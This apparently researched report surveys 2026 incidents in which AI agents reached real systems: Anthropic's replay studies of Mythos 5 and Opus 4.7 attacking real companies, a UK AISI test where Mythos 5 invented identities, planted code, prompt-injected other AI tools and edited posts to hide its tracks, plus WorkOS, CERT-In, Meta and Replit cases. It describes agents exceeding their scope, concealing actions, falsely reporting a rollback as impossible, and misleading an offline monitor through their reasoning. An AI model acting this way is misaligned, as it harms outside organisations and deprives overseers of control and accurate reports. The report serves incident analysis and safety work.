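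Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the system clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and its tools, and an alignment failure is a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic had told Claude it was offline, so the company thought Claude had arguably been reasonable to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models then known to be involved,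 had stopped on its own.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two faults in the models. It set these out in full on 9 September. One fault was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had written.

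It did not withdraw the operational explanation, and still thinks none of this would have happened in properly isolated environments. But the open connection explains only how Claude reached real systems, not why it kept attacking them for hours despite growing signs that they were real.

### Replaying the incidents

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers take a run's transcript up to a chosen moment, change something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

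Researchers replayed the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and in some replays they added details typical of live systems, such as security certificate information. These details raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays whether or not it had seen them.

Telling Mythos 5 outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica worked better. When researchers added a line saying so, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

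Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise real systems, but rarely did so while working on its plan.

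Part of the problem may be that the model tends to continue what it has started. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it read the reminder immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. The real run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. In July Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. That could still be right, because a rule at the start applies before the model has settled on a plan, but this result is a reason not to rely on it.

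Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already knew that its target was real, so a registration record showing a business several years old made little difference. It attacked or browsed the real site in about 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material and changed nothing. A note from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted, so it seems to have known the right rule but not applied it.

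The same method showed that the research model's restraint was less dependable than Anthropic had hoped. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic points out that the model might still have stopped later, since it would have had many more chances.

Allowing the model to quit made much more difference. In another set of replays, researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment was broken. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to quit eight times without being told it could. A working exit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, and adding one would have taken almost no effort.

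These experiments are better evidence of what influenced the models' behaviour than of what the models believed. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to investigate belief. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. But this tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. This could mean that the model was withholding information from its operators, though Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

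Resampling can mislead because each replay starts with the model's earlier bad behaviour in its context, and some of what follows may be imitation. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses from the outside world. Language models also classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Comparisons between two versions of a replay are more reliable than any single percentage, because a badly calibrated classifier should distort both in the same way. The fourth incident received only a preliminary assessment.

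### Newer models in a simulated repeat

Anthropic imitated the incidents on a simulated internet to test whether its newer models would behave better. Each model was given a capture-the-flag exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

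The newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but improvement has not been steady. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, scored 21% and 22%. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on these tasks too, although its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

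It is hard to estimate real-world risk from these rates. An automated auditor ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits.

The newer models did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so they might behave well on the real internet. Mythos 5's behaviour weakens that argument, because it had also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was attacking real companies. In 24% of its harmful runs in the repeat, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

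Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it thinks one decision probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had trained two versions of the model, and only one had practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

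All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. Its September account is much more critical of the company than its July one, which makes it more credible, but outsiders still need to check it. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's findings on the four incidents do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

METR published a review of Anthropic's work in October, but on a different subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's general claims about risk, using only its internal August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, though METR says nothing was redacted.

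### Which safeguards would have stopped the attacks

Anthropic ran several of its existing safeguards over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The filters on its public models would have ended every run almost immediately. The description of a hacking exercise is enough to trigger these filters, so testers cannot use them when measuring a model's hacking ability.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a safeguard called "auto mode" that checks each action before it happens. Anthropic also has an offline monitor, another Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour.

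| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on public models | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Would probably have missed it; flagged about 1% of actions | Would have caught it; flagged about half of the actions in the attack | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

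The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most worrying result in the table. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only what had happened, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A model's mistaken reasoning can apparently mislead its monitor too. The same problem could affect the search of 481 million transcripts, because Claude read them. That search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, but this is the only case where anyone can check its accuracy.

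Anthropic reports that the live monitors it built after the July incidents catch this behaviour reliably. It designed them for this kind of failure, so their success here is little evidence of how well they would detect a new kind.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to take basic precautions when they work with unreleased models that have reduced safeguards. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable in principle, watch runs live, and end any that leave their scope.

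Prompts should also state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox fails to block access, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to think anything it reaches is fake.

### Irregular's part, and the Meta and Google cases

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for letting the model onto the internet, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

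On 18 September, Google confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, which was also Google's testing partner, attributed these incidents and those at the other laboratories to the same security issues. The exercise again featured a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed passwords in one case, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in a public repository.

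Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real, which is better than Opus 4.7 did. But Anthropic made a similar point about its research model in July, and replays then showed that the model would usually have continued. Google would need to run similar replays to show that Gemini did not stop by chance.

Irregular says it notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, when Anthropic told Irregular about its own findings. Anthropic's review of its logs may therefore have brought Google's case to light, about two months after the break-ins happened. Google then waited about seven weeks to confirm the break-ins publicly, though it says it contacted the affected companies.

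Irregular's share of the blame is less clear than Meta's statement suggests. Irregular said the internet access was unintentional. However, a source told Sabin that such tests typically did have internet access, and that the laboratories and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations. Anthropic itself wrote of a "misunderstanding" with its partner. If that is right, the fault was partly that nobody had settled whether the tests would have internet access, and Anthropic wrote prompts that asserted an answer it had not checked.

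Anthropic accepts that both sides could have tested the connections beforehand and read the logs more carefully, and says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's own software contained the broken command that kept the Opus 4.6 version from giving up. But relying on one supplier let the same weakness affect three companies' models, and none of the companies noticed until late July.

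### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in the last week of July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also arranged for the developers' filters to be switched off. Nobody told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

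The institute ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to hijack other people's AI coding tools by prompt injection, planting hidden instructions where it thought the tools might read and obey them.

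The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut everything down within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm to anyone, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

In September Anthropic stressed that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents in any of its four incidents. In the British test, Mythos 5 did both. One agent edited its posts and also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's reassurance was accurate about the four incidents, but it does not predict what the model will do.

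Anthropic's original excuse was that the prompt in the Irregular exercises wrongly told Claude it was offline. That does not explain the British case, in which the institute had deliberately put its agents online and Mythos 5 still attacked outsiders. The institute's prompts had a different fault, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But in some runs it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

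The institute's researchers later rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

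UK AISI had some reason to look for a fault in the model because it had designed a permissive test, while Anthropic had some reason to blame the test. Their diagnosis is more credible because they reached much the same one despite these different incentives. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model has written that nothing around it is real. On that view, Anthropic can't dismiss the 31% and 33% rates of its newer models by saying that they recognised a test.

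## WorkOS and the Indian firms: companies entered by someone else's agent

The AI laboratories could explain their incidents because they had transcripts of what their agents read and wrote. A company that an agent breaks into has only its own logs, and can seldom tell from them who sent the agent or why. WorkOS, which sells sign-in and access-control software to other businesses, was in this position in autumn 2026. It first published an account that treated its breach as part of a rise in AI-driven attacks. Four days later it published another that attributed the breach to a researcher's agent that had escaped from a test.

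### The breach at WorkOS

The agent got into an internal application that WorkOS's sales staff used to look up customers. The application combined data from the customer database, the support system and conversations with customers. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, published on 6 November, the first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent copied records in bulk. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system that day. WorkOS traced the queries to the application and took it off the internet, but the bulk copying had already finished.

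The agent obtained names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, along with account histories and details of how customers used WorkOS's products. It also obtained summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS says the breach affected only its sales and support systems, and an outside forensics firm agreed. A breach of its main service could have been much worse, because other companies rely on WorkOS to sign in their own users. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), an article on a site that covers AI incidents, reports that WorkOS has at least 3,000 business customers but did not say in its update how many the breach affected.

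WorkOS disclosed the breach on 2 November in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* and began notifying customers. It already knew that the intruder had used "an AI-assisted offensive security framework". It linked to reports of AI agents in real intrusions and warned customers that someone might use the stolen details for phishing. On 4 November, Arghire's article about hackers using AI tools, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026), grouped the breach with two others.

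Between 3 and 5 November a security researcher contacted WorkOS and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework that uses AI agents for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). According to the researcher, the agent left its sandbox and reached WorkOS without the researcher intending it. If so, the breach was a case of overreach, like the laboratories' incidents, but involving one researcher rather than a large AI company.

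### Four gaps and the controls that would have closed them

WorkOS names four gaps in the application's protection. The application ran on an old platform for internal tools, and WorkOS had already moved most of its other tools to a newer one with stronger basic controls.

| Gap | What it allowed | Control that would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure | Anyone on the internet who found the application's programming interface could send it requests | Restricting access to the company's own network |
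| Weak credential | The agent logged in with a predictable credential meant for programmers' own machines | A check that stops development credentials from reaching live systems, and a strong credential in their place |
| No rate limit | After logging in, the agent could copy records as fast as the application could supply them | A cap on how many requests or records one account can make or fetch in a given time |
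| Slow detection | The agent had access for five days before anyone noticed | Automatic alerts for unfamiliar connections and unusual patterns of access |

The first two controls matter most because either could have kept this agent out, while the others would only have limited the damage. A cap of 100 records an hour, for example, would still let an agent take 12,000 records in five days, so a rate limit also needs an alert. An alert on 25 October could have ended the breach before the bulk copying began.

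None of these controls is specific to AI. An ordinary script could have found the same opening and tried the same credential. The agent's access was still unauthorised, however easy the credential was to guess.

WorkOS cut off internet access to the application on 30 October and to all its internally developed tools the next day. Over the same two days it removed the weak credential and revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services. Bot Mutiny reports that WorkOS was still moving its remaining tools to the newer platform and adding checks and alerts in early November.

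### What rests on the researcher's word

The researcher gave WorkOS request details, timestamps and other traces of the activity. WorkOS and the forensics firm compared these with the company's logs and concluded that the claim was genuine. This is good evidence that the researcher's agent broke in, since an impostor would have struggled to match request details that WorkOS had not published.

It is much weaker evidence of what the researcher intended. WorkOS's logs could show which requests arrived and when, but not whether the agent had escaped from a sandbox or its operator had pointed it at the company. They also can't show what happened to the data afterwards, including whether other copies exist. WorkOS says the researcher "confirmed" deleting all of it and sharing none, but this is the researcher's own assurance.

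WorkOS nonetheless says outright that the breach "wasn't the work of an actor with malicious intent". That conclusion helps WorkOS by reassuring its customers, and it helps the researcher because hacking laws generally punish people who break in knowingly.

Bot Mutiny points out that WorkOS has not named the researcher or said how the agent escaped, which model it ran on or what safeguards surrounded it. It is also unclear why the agent chose WorkOS. In some of the laboratories' cases, the choice of target had a simple explanation, such as a fictional target that shared its name with a real company.

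The five days between the first access and the bulk copying are also hard to explain. Either the agent ran throughout, and the researcher left a hacking tool unsupervised for most of a week, or there were several runs and it got out more than once. Both would be careless, and a sceptic could add that the researcher might have noticed the first access and allowed the second.

The innocent explanation is still more likely. A thief would have had little reason to contact the victim and hand over evidence, and the laboratories' incidents show that agents do escape test environments and attack real companies. But the researcher may have expected to be traced and wanted to offer an explanation before that happened. Records from the test, including the agent's instructions and the sandbox's network settings, would be better evidence either way than anything WorkOS holds.

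### Telling a runaway agent from a criminal's

WorkOS had identified the kind of tool before it knew who was responsible, but this did little to identify the attacker because criminals and spies also use ARTEX. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares it to Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two older tools that both security testers and attackers have long used. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China used ARTEX in a campaign against roughly 200 organisations.

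Signs that an agent is working without much human direction don't settle whether it is being misused either, because an attacker can set a broad goal and leave the agent to work out the rest. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes a novice who broke into 14 companies this way with two commercial AI agents. Such an agent might make decisions for hours without a human, but this would still be misuse.

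An intruder's actions after getting in can be more informative. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes agents that also installed payment skimmers, programs that copy shoppers' card details, on retail websites. A skimmer keeps collecting card details for someone to use or sell, so it is strong evidence of a criminal operator. Its absence proves little, because a spy or a fraudster preparing phishing emails might just copy a customer list and leave, as the agent at WorkOS did.

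A runaway agent can also do things that look malicious. The laboratories' agents stole credentials, and one published a malicious software package, to get a better test score. Repeat visits can come from either criminals' agents or runaway ones. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, has seen criminals' agents return within days to victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses. It has also seen agents from AI companies' tests find and use the same exposed credential in separate operations.

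So a victim can sometimes recognise a criminal's agent, but can rarely show from its own logs that an agent was a runaway. In the invoice example, an investigator could tell overreach from misuse by reading the agent's instructions and what it had read before its query. When the agent belongs to someone else, its operator holds that record, and the victim may not know who the operator is.

This makes little practical difference for the first few days. Whoever was responsible, the victim has to close the opening, replace its credentials and warn the people whose data was taken. WorkOS did all of this before the researcher made contact. The distinction matters more later, when the company has to judge whether someone is likely to exploit the data and whether to involve the police. Until the company has evidence from the operator, it is safer to assume a crime, because treating an accident as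 a crime loses some time and money, while the opposite mistake may leave customers off guard when phishing emails arrive.

### The disclosures in India

On 15 October 2026, ten days before the first access at WorkOS, CERT-In announced that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. It rated the notice critical and published it on its *Advisories* page. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) calls the announcement India's first official account of this kind.

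The notice covers two groups of incidents. In one, criminals used freely available AI hacking tools to break in for money. Several AI model providers reported the other group to CERT-In, saying that their own agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation on the internet. These agents had read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in application settings and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. CERT-In calls the weaknesses behind both groups of incidents "conventional". The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) mentions keys left in the history of public repositories. Such a key is easy to overlook, and the owner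 has to revoke it because deleting it from the current version of the code leaves it readable in earlier ones.

None of the affected organisations noticed the agents, and there was some confusion about who did. Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In* (2026) relays a report in The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that CERT-In's search for such behaviour had contributed to the disclosure. According to the notice, CERT-In's search uncovered the criminal campaign, but in every case involving a provider's test, the provider found the access in an internal review and reported it.

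Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder itself, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (Willing, 2026). But that attack left far more to notice than a few reads with a working credential would. At WorkOS, too, the volume of queries revealed the agent. An agent that reads records at the pace of a busy salesperson might never be noticed.

CERT-In did not name the providers or the organisations, and its description of the test incidents doesn't give dates, the number of organisations or the number of records that agents read. People whose personal data was in those records can't tell from the notice whether they were affected. Readers also can't tell whether AI companies have already made any of these incidents public. Google's break-ins with exposed credentials would fit CERT-In's description, but so would many other cases.

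One reason to withhold some details is that naming an organisation before it has fixed its systems would invite further attacks. Another is that providers might report less if CERT-In named them each time, but this reason is weaker because some companies have accepted being named. OpenAI, for example, has apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times. CERT-In could also have published the number of incidents and the kinds of organisation involved without identifying anyone.

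The secrecy makes it hard to judge how common these break-ins are. CERT-In learned of them only because providers searched their records and chose to report what they found. A provider or lone researcher who never checked the logs would have had nothing to disclose. The true number is probably higher than the number disclosed, but nobody can say by how much.

### No contract and no say in the safeguards

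A company that runs its own agent can limit what the agent's token can access, record its actions and shut it down. If it buys the agent from a supplier, it can ask for safeguards in the contract. WorkOS and the Indian organisations could do none of this, because they had no agreement with whoever ran the agents and did not know about the tests. The operators chose the model, built the sandbox and decided how closely to watch it, but when those precautions failed, the damage fell on WorkOS and the Indian organisations.

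The lack of a contract also matters after a breach. A business customer can use a contract to require a supplier to report incidents promptly, keep records for investigators and prove that it has deleted data. WorkOS had no contract with the researcher, so it had to ask for evidence and was lucky that the researcher cooperated. A victim can still go to the police or to court, but it first needs to know whom to accuse. WorkOS's customers had contracts with WorkOS, but none with the person who held excerpts of their Slack conversations.

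Rules for AI laboratories would reduce this risk but not remove it, because anyone can run ARTEX. Potential victims do control their own systems. Bot Mutiny reports that on 3 November WorkOS began regularly testing its internet-facing systems with ARTEX. That should help it find exposed tools and guessable credentials before a stranger's agent does, provided it keeps its own agent within its own systems.

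## Meta's internal data exposure and other accidents with valid access

Unlike the outsiders' agents that broke into WorkOS and the Indian organisations, a company's own agent already has an account and a credential. It can still lead to unauthorised access, as one did at Meta in March 2026. The agent answered a question on an internal forum without anyone's approval, an employee followed its advice, and for about two hours staff could see data they were not cleared for.

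### A question on an internal forum

The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the incident on 18 March, using internal messages and Meta's incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on a staff forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse the question. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

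The AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), a copy of a report by the news site The Verge, adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer. The advice was wrong, and after an employee acted on it, Meta staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

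Reports differ in how they describe the person who followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* refers to "a second employee", while OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* identifies them as the person who had asked the question. Both can be right, since the person who asked was not the engineer who ran the agent.

### Did the agent open the data itself?

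Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks.

Meta has an interest in this version, because a careless engineer is less alarming than an agent that overrides access controls. But the account doesn't come only from Meta's spokesperson. The Decoder's summary of The Information's report also describes an employee following the agent's advice, and The Information had seen internal Meta documents.

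Other outlets give the agent a larger role. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, an item on an investors' news feed, says the agent "bypassed" Meta's access management. It also dates the incident to 18 March, the day the story broke, although The Information reported that it happened the week before. ComplexDiscovery says the content of the agent's post opened access to the data, and Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, describes the post as an analysis of company and user data. Speak, in *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident*, says an engineer asked for help with a confidential design document and the agent replied with passages from unrelated internal pages.

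These versions conflict with each other and with Meta's. Speak attributes hers to reports based on internal messages, but The Information had such messages and describes a forum question. Some of the confusion may come from The Information's opening sentence, which says the agent caused the alert "by taking action without approval that led to the exposure". The unapproved action was posting an answer, but a hurried reader could take it to mean opening the data. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), omits the employee's part.

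By far the most likely explanation is therefore that a person acted on bad advice. The agent still overreached by publishing an answer that it should have shown only to the engineer, who lost the chance to check it before anyone else used it. But a colleague could have given the same wrong answer, and companies also expose data internally without an agent's involvement. After a separate exposure of data from Meta's employee-tracking programme, the company's chief technology officer said the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

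Meta has confirmed the incident and its severity, and says that "no user data was mishandled". It also found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. Meta also said that the data did not leak outside the company, according to Knowles (2026) in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*. The statement about mishandling covers user data but not company data, and an employee might have looked at a record without doing anything Meta would call mishandling. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not published a detailed account. Outsiders don't know what the agent advised, what the employee changed or how many people could see the data.

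### Why identity checks did not help

Identity checks have two parts. Authentication establishes which account is making a request, usually from a credential, and authorisation determines whether that account is allowed to make it. Neither checks the reason for the request.

Every step at Meta probably passed both checks. *The confused deputy problem*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, lists the steps: the engineer was allowed to use the agent, the agent was allowed to work on the engineer's behalf, and the employee who changed the permissions was allowed to change them. After that, the system would have treated anyone who opened the data as entitled to it, because the new permissions gave them access.

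VentureBeat likewise writes that the agent had valid credentials and passed every identity check, though it acknowledges that no forensic account is public. Both accounts are inferences about what happened inside Meta's systems, but they are reasonable, since none of the first-hand reports mentions a stolen password or a forged token. VentureBeat's claim that the agent operated with privileged access is less well supported, because it goes beyond anything Meta has said.

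The Meta incident is a poor match for Hardy's example of a confused deputy, though Roval AI and VentureBeat both give it that label. In Hardy's example, the compiler at Tymshare used its own authority on behalf of a customer who lacked it. At Meta, nobody is known to have asked the agent for forbidden data, and the agent apparently used no authority beyond the ability to post. The employee who followed its advice exposed the data using their own authority.

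The invoice agent is a clearer example of an access check that does not account for purpose. The payroll database could refuse the agent's query for salaries only if it had information that the task was to match invoices and that reading salaries was not a proper way to do it. A survey in Kiteworks' *AI Agents* found that 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents use their access, though Kiteworks sells data controls and benefits from that finding.

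NHI Mgmt Group argues that this undermines least privilege. An administrator who grants permissions in advance has to know roughly what the account will do, but an agent chooses its actions and tools as it works. This is a problem for an agent with a broad job, but much less so for one that matches invoices, which never needs payroll access whatever steps it chooses.

A simple restriction would also have helped at Meta. If the agent could have drafted answers but not posted them, the engineer would have had to publish the advice and might have checked it first. Software can enforce that rule without judging anyone's purpose. Some security products try to judge an agent's purpose, but companies can remove many unnecessary permissions without them.

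The employee's change is harder to guard against, because an engineer who manages access needs permission to alter it, and this engineer made a mistake in using that permission. Requiring a second person to approve changes that open sensitive data would be a sensible precaution, though it would also slow down legitimate work.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

The exposure at Meta began with an answer that nobody had approved. In another accident, in July 2025, an agent disobeyed a direct instruction. The agent was made by Replit, whose software builds applications from written requests. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. The application and its database were both inside Replit, according to *Fast Company*, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base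 de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation on the rollback function, including how it affects database changes.

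When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing, and that it had run commands without permission. Only the commands are a matter of record. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake without reliable information about the cause, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said about the database.

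The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. According to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, Replit's applications had used one database for both development and live data, so an agent with permission to edit during development could also edit the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. After these changes, SaaStr still described code freeze violations as a large issue.

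An agent can also lose instructions while it is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox and to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting emails, ignored three messages telling it to stop, and kept going until she ran to another device to halt it. Yue thought the software had dropped her instruction when it condensed the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits. VentureBeat reported her account but could not verify it. If her explanation is right, the instruction was lost because it existed only in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete emails.

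### Damage is not the same as access

Lemkin lost the records in a database that his agent had permission to use, but no stranger is known to have seen them. At Meta the data stayed intact, but people without clearance could read it. Security specialists would call Lemkin's case a loss of availability and Meta's a loss of confidentiality.

A company can restore deleted records from a good backup, but it can't undo an exposure once someone has read the data. Deletions are also usually easier to notice, because an application stops working or a customer complains. There is no such sign when an agent reads the wrong file with a valid credential.

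Safeguards that stop an agent from damaging data may still let it read that data. Replit's current documentation says its agent cannot modify the production database, which holds an application's live data. For most applications, however, the agent can still read that data through a read-only copy. This arrangement helps owners who want the agent to find a fault, and it would have prevented the deletion that Lemkin suffered. It would do little for a company mainly worried about the agent reading its customers' private records.

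### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Most public accidents seem to involve damage, judging by the largest collection of cases. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security software vendor Cyera, gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and forums where programmers discuss failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand.

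This left 344 cases that they consider verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. They then sort incidents by kind of harm.

| Kind of incident | Cases | An example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access controls or bypassed restrictions | 59 | An agent told to close one cryptocurrency position moved nearly all the user's available balance to another of the user's wallets |
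| Exposed data and secrets | 22 | A coding agent displayed keys stored on a programmer's machine |
| Deleted data or code | 65 | An agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms |
| Disrupted services | 30 | An agent deleted and recreated part of a live environment at Amazon, causing an outage of about 13 hours |
| Silent errors in data | 23 | Agents invented records that passed as real |
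| Financial loss | 19 | An agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000 |

The exposure cases are about a tenth of the total. Adding every case of weak access control would raise the share to 37%, but that count would be too broad. It would include cases in which nobody gained access to forbidden data, such as unauthorised transfers of money between a user's own wallets.

Several of these weaknesses combined at PocketOS. In April 2026 its agent, which was supposed to be working in a test environment, ran into a credential problem and deleted the live database in nine seconds. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) attributes the scale of the damage to human design choices, including excessive access and fragile backups. PocketOS had to rely partly on a three-month-old copy to recover, so it lost some data permanently.

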